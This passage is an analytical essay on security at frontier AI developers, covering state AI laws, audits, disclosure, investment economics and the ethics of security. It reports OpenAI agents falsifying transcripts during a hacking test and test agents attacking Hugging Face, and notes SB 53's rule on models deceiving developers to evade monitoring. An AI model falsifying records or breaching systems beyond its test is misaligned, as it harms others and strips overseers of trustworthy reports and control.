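Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Before releasing a model, every developer covered by the law must publish a transparency report with details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions.

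A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), the report includes the incident's date, a short description, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

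The law defines an incident narrowly. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule until someone was hurt. By then the warning would be of little use to other developers facing the same attackers. An incident also counts if it causes catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that a fall in share value is not property damage, so the commercial loss from a theft would not qualify.

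The law also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happened during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their transcripts during a hacking test. Whether OpenAI had to report this depends on whether a hacking test counts as a test designed to provoke deception.

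Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

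An OpenAI engineer who warned today that a shared code repository was too open might not qualify for the law's protection, because their job may not involve critical incidents and the danger may not be catastrophic. The law also doesn't protect conversations with outside researchers or journalists, so it would not settle the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October.

### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

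The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed went further than SB 53. According to ARI, it would have required reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, so a state official could have challenged a plan for being too weak. The final version omits that standard. Delaney and colleagues describe the final text as substantially identical to California's and note that neither law sets a minimum for a developer's plan.

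New York's law adds a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a supervisory office in the state's financial regulator, and higher fines for repeat violations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The supervisory office may be the most useful addition, because somebody with relevant expertise will be responsible for reading what the companies submit.

Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. ARI reported in November 2025 that legislators from both parties in Illinois and Michigan had introduced bills that would require outside audits. A mandatory audit would add more to the Californian model than a shorter deadline does, because auditors would check whether a company describes its security accurately.

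The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Each auditor's usefulness will depend on what the company lets the auditor see and who receives the findings.

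| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attackers covered** | At least insiders and well-funded criminals, and states if the company expects them | Internal and external parties, with no level of skill specified | As in California | None named in the reported terms |
| **Insiders named** | Yes, including AI models | Yes, as "internal parties" | As in California | Not in the reported terms |
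| **Proof required** | A full report to the AI Office and a public summary | A published framework and summaries of internal risks for the state | As in California, with a supervisory office | An outside auditor and a board committee |
| **Maximum penalty** | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |

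A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million per violation in California. A large developer might accept the Californian fine as a business expense, although it would also have to consider the bad publicity.

### Who checks that the security exists

The EU code normally requires a signatory to let independent evaluators test what its model can do, but it requires an independent review of the company's security only if the company's own expertise is inadequate. A leading developer can easily say that its expertise is good enough.

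*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside auditors should examine both. The audits it proposes would cover the theft of models and user data, and would look at the whole company, because risk also depends on its machines and on how it makes decisions.

The paper distinguishes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, they can rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for all advanced developers. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers and consider the two highest unachievable for now.

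A second-level audit could answer questions that the public can't. An auditor with access to Anthropic's records could have counted the employees who could reach the weights in May 2025, checked the exceptions to the company's controls, and said whether the company met its earlier standard before it changed the wording. The auditor would not have had to publish the records.

Financial auditing shows that companies can look for a lenient auditor when they choose and pay their own. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait for a set period before moving to or from the industry, and they want a separate body to supervise them. Audits can also become box-ticking, or go out of date within weeks as a company changes its systems. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would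 probably gain work if audits became common.

Auditors are a security risk. Anyone who can examine model weights, staff records and access logs is an insider, and an intelligence service might find a small auditing firm easier to infiltrate than its client. The paper suggests showing the most sensitive material only to some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies could also use AI to summarise material they can't share directly.

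### What to publish and what to keep back

A public account of a company's defences may help an attacker choose a way around them. Delaney and colleagues recommend a confidential report on insiders, provided as an annex for regulators. It would give the number of people at each level of access, staff vetting results, records of security violations and monitoring methods.

The danger of publishing security measures depends on how much detail is disclosed. If a company announces that copying its weights requires two people's approval, a thief learns little he couldn't have guessed, and may be deterred. But a thief who knows that copying more than ten gigabytes in a day triggers an alert can avoid it by copying less. A company can therefore publish which attackers it prepares for, which kinds of control it uses and who is responsible for them, while withholding thresholds, the location of sensors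 and known weaknesses.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law allows companies to remove details from their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Companies must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. These duties make it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing gap behind a claim of secrecy, but only if someone entitled to see the full version asks for it.

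Confidential reports also give attackers a new target. The AI Office will hold descriptions of most leading developers' defences, and an attacker who broke into its files could compare them and pick the weakest company. Regulators can reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive parts at the developer's premises and keeping only their own conclusions.

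## What security is worth: a cost, an asset or an end in itself

The law can set a minimum for a developer's security, but the company still has to decide how much further to go, and that depends partly on what it thinks security is for. Economists usually treat security as a cost that pays for itself by preventing losses. Managers may also see it as an asset that attracts customers and keeps competitors from catching up. Political theorists have asked whether security is worth having for its own sake.

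### The losses it prevents

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend on protecting a set of information. Let v be the probability of a breach if the firm spends nothing more, and L the money it would then lose. Spending a sum z reduces the probability to S(z, v). The firm should choose the z that gives the lowest total of remaining expected loss and spending:

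S(z, v) × L + z.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, and that no sum removes the risk entirely. In its simplest form, one of the functions they study is

S(z, v) = v / (az + 1),

where a measures how much a dollar achieves. The total is lowest when the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. That happens when vaL / (az + 1)² = 1, so the best sum is

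z* = (√(vaL) − 1) / a.

If vaL is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing more.

Suppose an AI developer has a 50 percent chance of a breach (v = 0.5) that would cost it $1 billion (L), and the first $10 million it spends on security would halve that risk (a = one ten-millionth per dollar). Then vaL is 50, and the best amount to spend is about $61 million. This lowers the risk to 7 percent and the expected loss from $500 million to $71 million. The company shouldn't spend another $61 million, because that would save only about $33 million more.

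For the two families of functions that Gordon and Loeb studied, the optimal spending never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss (vL/e). In this example that limit is $184 million, and the company spends much less.

They also found that a firm shouldn't always spend most on its most vulnerable information. Under their second family of functions, v^(az+1), with the same a and L, the firm should spend about $129 million if v is 0.8 but nothing if v is 0.99, because spending hardly reduces a risk that high. A research idea that hundreds of employees can explain from memory may be too vulnerable for spending to help much, while the model weights are not. Under the first function, however, the best amount to spend keeps rising with v, so the advice depends on which function describes the secret.

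Nobody derived these functions from records of real breaches. The CSU Cybersecurity Center's lecture slides, *Gordon-Loeb Models*, note that the model comes from economic concepts "without using any data". *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later and less mathematical account, acknowledges that the 37 percent rule can fail when its assumptions don't hold.

One of those assumptions is doubtful for an AI developer, because some security measures achieve little until they are complete. If a company guards nine copies of its weights but forgets the tenth, a thief can take the tenth, so much of the benefit comes only once the last copy is guarded. The right amount to spend may then be more than 37 percent of the expected loss. The rule is useful as a warning against unlimited budgets, but doesn't give a company good reason to stop a half-finished project.

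The loss from a stolen model is also hard to estimate. *Investing in Cybersecurity* advises a firm to divide its information into sets, estimate the value and vulnerability of each, and keep spending wherever the next $1 million saves more than $1 million. The firm in its example makes household appliances and can look at what breaches have cost similar firms, but an AI developer has hardly any recorded model thefts to go by.

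### Losses that fall on other people

A breach at an AI developer can also hurt its customers, other companies and the public. Suppose that in the example the losses total $10 billion, of which the company bears $1 billion.

| | If the company counts only its own loss | If it counts everybody's loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss from a breach** | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| **Best spending** | $61 million | $214 million |
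| **Remaining risk** | 7.1 percent | 2.2 percent |
| **Expected loss to everybody** | $707 million | $224 million |

The additional $153 million would reduce the total expected loss by more than $480 million, but the company's own by only about $48 million. A company acting in its shareholders' interest will therefore not spend it. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), costs that fall on others may lead to "rational underinvestment". The managers in the example calculated correctly, so better information about the risk would not change their decision.

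Fines and lawsuits can make a company pay for more of the harm from a security breach. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, examined legal cases to estimate how far American law already does this. They also extended the economic model of security investment to cover attackers who move on to another target. A thief who would accept any leading AI model can pick the least protected company, so one developer's improvements may increase the danger to its competitors. This is an argument for a minimum security standard that applies to all developers.

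Lawsuits can't make a company pay more than it has. If a stolen model caused more damage than the company was worth, the owners' loss would stop at bankruptcy and other people would bear the rest. Insurance often fills such gaps, and insurers can charge careless customers more. But Anthropic told investors in 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole industry, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

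An incident at one company can also harm its competitors. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A developer therefore has a selfish reason to help its competitors with security, for example by telling them about a new method of attack.

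### What security can earn

*Investing in Cybersecurity* already includes sales lost through a damaged reputation in L. Security is an asset in a stronger sense if it brings in money even when nobody attacks. If each dollar the developer spends on security also earns 50 cents of profit from customers who value the protection, the net cost of that dollar is only 50 cents. The best amount to spend then rises from $61 million to $90 million, and the risk falls to 5 percent.

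The 50 cents are invented, and the real return is hard to observe because customers can't see how well a developer guards its servers. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the example of used cars. When buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, and its owner has little reason to sell. A developer with excellent security may likewise earn no more from it than a competitor that merely claims to have it. Independent audits would help honest companies by giving customers something to compare.

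Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares the following month. The prospectus gives some idea of how a developer presents security to prospective investors. It devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, whereas SpaceX, which owns xAI, had devoted 38 pages to them in its own filing.

Anthropic warns that hackers, foreign states or insiders with access to its systems could obtain information about its models, finances and users. It describes two ways an insider might work for somebody else. Outsiders may pressure existing employees, and Constantin reports that Anthropic's filing names state-backed actors and competitors as possible sources of that pressure. Impostors may also apply for jobs, and Anthropic writes that "we have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted" by applicants using false identities.

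Companies write long lists of risks partly because an investor who was warned will find it harder to sue, so a long list is weak evidence of danger. The sentence about job applicants deserves more weight because in it the company states that something has already happened, and a company can be sued for selling shares on a false statement of fact.

The prospectus warns of some insiders whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes, namely employees with access to the weights and anyone working for a state. The two documents are consistent, because a company can warn of an attack without promising to stop it. But an investor who read only the standard's promise of protection against "most attackers" would see less risk than one who read the prospectus.

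Anthropic also links its income to its reputation for safety. It says that failing to manage the risks of AI could harm its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But a draft of its prospectus called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, and gave no amount, as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports. Safety here includes much more than protection against theft, such as testing how models behave. Still, Anthropic probably can't say what security earns if it can't say what safety, its best-known quality, earns.

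Government contracts, often cited as a reward for good security, also depend on other things, as Anthropic's experience shows. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. The dispute arose because Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

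That dispute was about permitted uses, but it left Anthropic with a label that sounds like a judgment of its security. A reputation for security can thus lose value even when the security has not changed. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company warns that some customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, and that its reputation could suffer significantly whatever the final outcome.

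Security helps a developer keep its lead over competitors. The developer can charge more while its model is better than the others, and that period is shorter if a competitor steals its methods. Security also makes some promises believable. If a developer promises to offer a dangerous model only to selected customers, it can keep that promise only as long as nobody copies the weights.

Companies may also want people to see them improving their security. OpenAI's announcement of its November security sprint quotes the head of Cathedral, its new partner, as saying that OpenAI is "setting an important example". Praise from a business partner is weak evidence of how good the defences are.

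### Wolfers, Baldwin and Shue

Security that prevents losses or earns profits has instrumental value, meaning that people want it for what it brings about. Something has intrinsic value if it is good in itself. Money is the usual example of instrumental value, and happiness of intrinsic value.

In "'National Security' as an Ambiguous Symbol" (1952), the political scientist Arnold Wolfers distinguished two senses of security. Objective security is the absence of threats to things one already has and values, and subjective security is the absence of fear that someone will attack them. A state may fear an attack more or less than the actual threat warrants.

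Wolfers called security a negative value, the absence of an evil, and did not rank it above all other ends. He argued that a state has to give up something else it values for every increase in security. He also warned that politicians could attach the phrase "national security" to almost any policy they liked, because the phrase is vague but sounds precise.

David Baldwin's "The Concept of Security" (1997) compares three views of how much priority security should have over other goals. On the prime-value approach, security comes before every other goal, because nobody can enjoy wealth or freedom without it. Baldwin replied that the same is true of air, water and food. People need a certain amount of each, but someone who has enough water will not give up everything else for another glass. On the core-value approach, security is one of several especially important goals. This view is more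 moderate, but it gives a government no way to choose between those goals when money is short.

Baldwin preferred the marginal-value approach, in which the value of more security depends on how much one already has and what else the same resources could buy. Gordon and Loeb apply the same reasoning to companies, arguing that a company should stop spending on security when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of loss.

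Baldwin's three approaches concern how much security to choose, not why it is valuable. People value friendship for its own sake, for example, but don't spend every evening with friends. Similarly, even if security has intrinsic value, it doesn't follow that a company should buy as much of it as possible.

The philosopher Henry Shue made a stronger claim for security in *Basic Rights* (1980), but only for the physical security of persons. A right is basic, in his sense, if people can't enjoy any other right without it. Someone who can expect a beating for attending a meeting isn't free to attend it, even if the constitution guarantees that freedom. Safety from the beating is part of the freedom to assemble, not a replaceable means of obtaining it.

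Shue argues that security has special status because it is part of every other right, and that nobody can coherently sacrifice it to obtain one of them. His argument doesn't require security to be pleasant or good in itself. He also holds that society should guarantee people's rights against standard threats, meaning the common and serious dangers it can foresee and resist, but doesn't have to protect everyone from everything.

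### A company's secrets and the people behind them

Two people could live equally long and pleasant lives, and never be attacked, even though one of them was in serious danger for years without knowing it. If the safe person's life was better, security has some value in itself, apart from its effects. People will disagree about whether it was better, but the idea is not absurd, because people care whether their safety depends on luck.

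Suppose two developers have identical models, but one has strong protection and the other almost none. Nobody tries to steal from either, and both models become obsolete after three years. If customers never learned of the difference, the protected company has spent more and gained nothing for it. Security can free a person from fear, but a company has no fear, and keeping a secret does not benefit the secret itself, so the company's protection is valuable only as a means to other ends.

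Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has no further reason to keep them secret, and nobody thinks it has lost something valuable merely because it no longer protects them. By contrast, a person who gave up physical safety would lose something even if no attack followed, at least in peace of mind.

Constantin reports that the head of Strider, a company that advises on state espionage, has said hostile governments target big technology firms "in the same way" as countries. This may be a good reason for such firms to learn from government security services, but it doesn't give a firm's secrets the moral importance of a country's safety. A country's security matters largely because people live there, so even the state may be a means to protecting them.

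People also depend on a developer's security, and Shue's argument applies to them more directly. An employee whose family abroad receives threats from an intelligence service has lost physical security in Shue's sense. A customer whose private conversations leak may face blackmail or violence, for example if they wrote about an abusive partner. People who could be attacked with the help of a stolen model have the same basic right to physical security, even if they have never heard of the company.

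For such people, the company's security is still a means, but a means to something that Shue thinks nobody may trade for ordinary gains. A developer therefore can't use profits to justify a serious risk of helping someone make a biological weapon, though it might accept a risk to its own chip designs on those grounds. The designs that Linwei Ding took were valuable to Google, but their theft threatened nobody's life. So a company has a reason to rank its secrets by the harm that others could suffer as well as by their commercial value.

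Shue's argument covers only standard threats, which raises the harder question of whether attacks by foreign intelligence services count. Such attacks are rare for most businesses, which may reasonably leave them to the state. But developers of leading AI models can foresee these attacks and warn about them themselves. If a model could help to kill many people, it is difficult to see why attacks by states shouldn't count as standard threats for its developer. However, a duty to resist them can't require more than anyone can do, and in 2024 RAND thought that nobody could fully protect an online model from the most capable states. A developer that can't protect its model would have to seek government help or consider whether to build the model yet.

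### Speed against security

These views lead to different responses to the complaint that AI companies put speed first. Frenkel and colleagues report that two OpenAI employees wrote to executives months before the company's test agents attacked Hugging Face. The employees warned that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say nobody added further protections.

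NDTV reports that Will DePue, the former OpenAI researcher who blamed competition, wrote of AI leaders that "it is more important to them to move fast than to be secure", even when the danger comes from hostile states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned the board about Chinese espionage, called his dismissal politically motivated, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). An OpenAI spokeswoman said the dismissal had nothing to do with his memo, according to The Daily Beast.

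OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri told the New York Times that the company takes security concerns seriously, has slowed some of its development and recognises "a need to move faster" in improving its security practices. OpenAI also describes protecting technology, data and people as a matter of national importance. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk.

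The emails are better evidence than the general statements on either side, because New York Times reporters saw them. Pusateri disputed the account of how OpenAI treats such warnings but didn't deny the exchange. The emails may be unrepresentative, because staff whose requests succeeded have no reason to go to the press and because the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and a critic of OpenAI, blamed "very bad security" there but added that other AI companies were not much better.

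Wolfers would probably have been suspicious of the phrase "national importance", because it doesn't specify which secrets OpenAI protects, from whom, or what the company will give up to protect them. Postponing a release shows what a company will give up better than a statement can, and both companies postponed models in 2026.

If security is worth only the losses it prevents, executives can decide whether to delay work for its sake by comparing those losses with the cost of the delay. Suppose a month's delay costs a company $200 million and a breach would cost it $1 billion. The delay pays for the company only if it reduces the risk of a breach by at least 20 percentage points. If a breach would cost everyone, including the company, a total of $10 billion, a reduction of 2 points is enough to justify the delay. An executive who counts only the company's losses may therefore refuse a delay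 that reduces the risk by between 2 and 20 points, even though it would benefit the world overall.

The executives may also have misjudged the company's own interest. OpenAI later paused training twice and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' security concerns. This disrupted the schedule the executives had wanted to protect, though it is uncertain whether better monitoring in the spring would have prevented any of it.

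For a company that regards security as an asset, speed and security conflict less than DePue suggests. A developer that gains one month by skipping reviews, and lets a competitor copy three months of research, loses two months of its lead over that competitor. But managers who judge by what they can see will tend to give speed too much weight, because everyone at the company notices a delay, while a theft may go undetected for years.

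Shue's argument leaves the least room for trading security against other goals. Under it, a company may risk its own secrets to release a chatbot sooner, but may not for the same reason expose strangers to serious physical danger when they have no say in the decision.

OpenAI hopes AI will make the choice easier by making security cheaper. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company's ChatGPT Work found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes and needed another hour to address them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). OpenAI also uses AI to sort nearly all security alerts before an analyst sees them. A personal website is far simpler than a developer's network, and OpenAI sells these tools, so the example shows only that some routine work has become much faster.

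Gordon and Loeb's formula gives a rough estimate of what cheaper security could achieve for the developer with $1 billion at stake. Suppose AI makes each dollar of defence ten times as effective, but may also help attackers enough to raise the initial risk from 50 to 90 percent.

| | Best spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither side has better AI** | $61 million | 7.1 percent |
| **Only the defender has it** | $21 million | 2.2 percent |
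| **Both sides have it** | $29 million | 3.0 percent |
| **Only the attackers have it** | $85 million | 9.5 percent |

On these invented figures, a defender who adopts the tools is better off even if attackers have them too, and a company that is slow to use them pays more for worse protection. This ranking could change if AI helped attackers more than assumed here. OpenAI thinks freely available models are only a few months behind the best ones in hacking ability, so defenders may not have long to find and repair their weaknesses before many more attackers can look for them.
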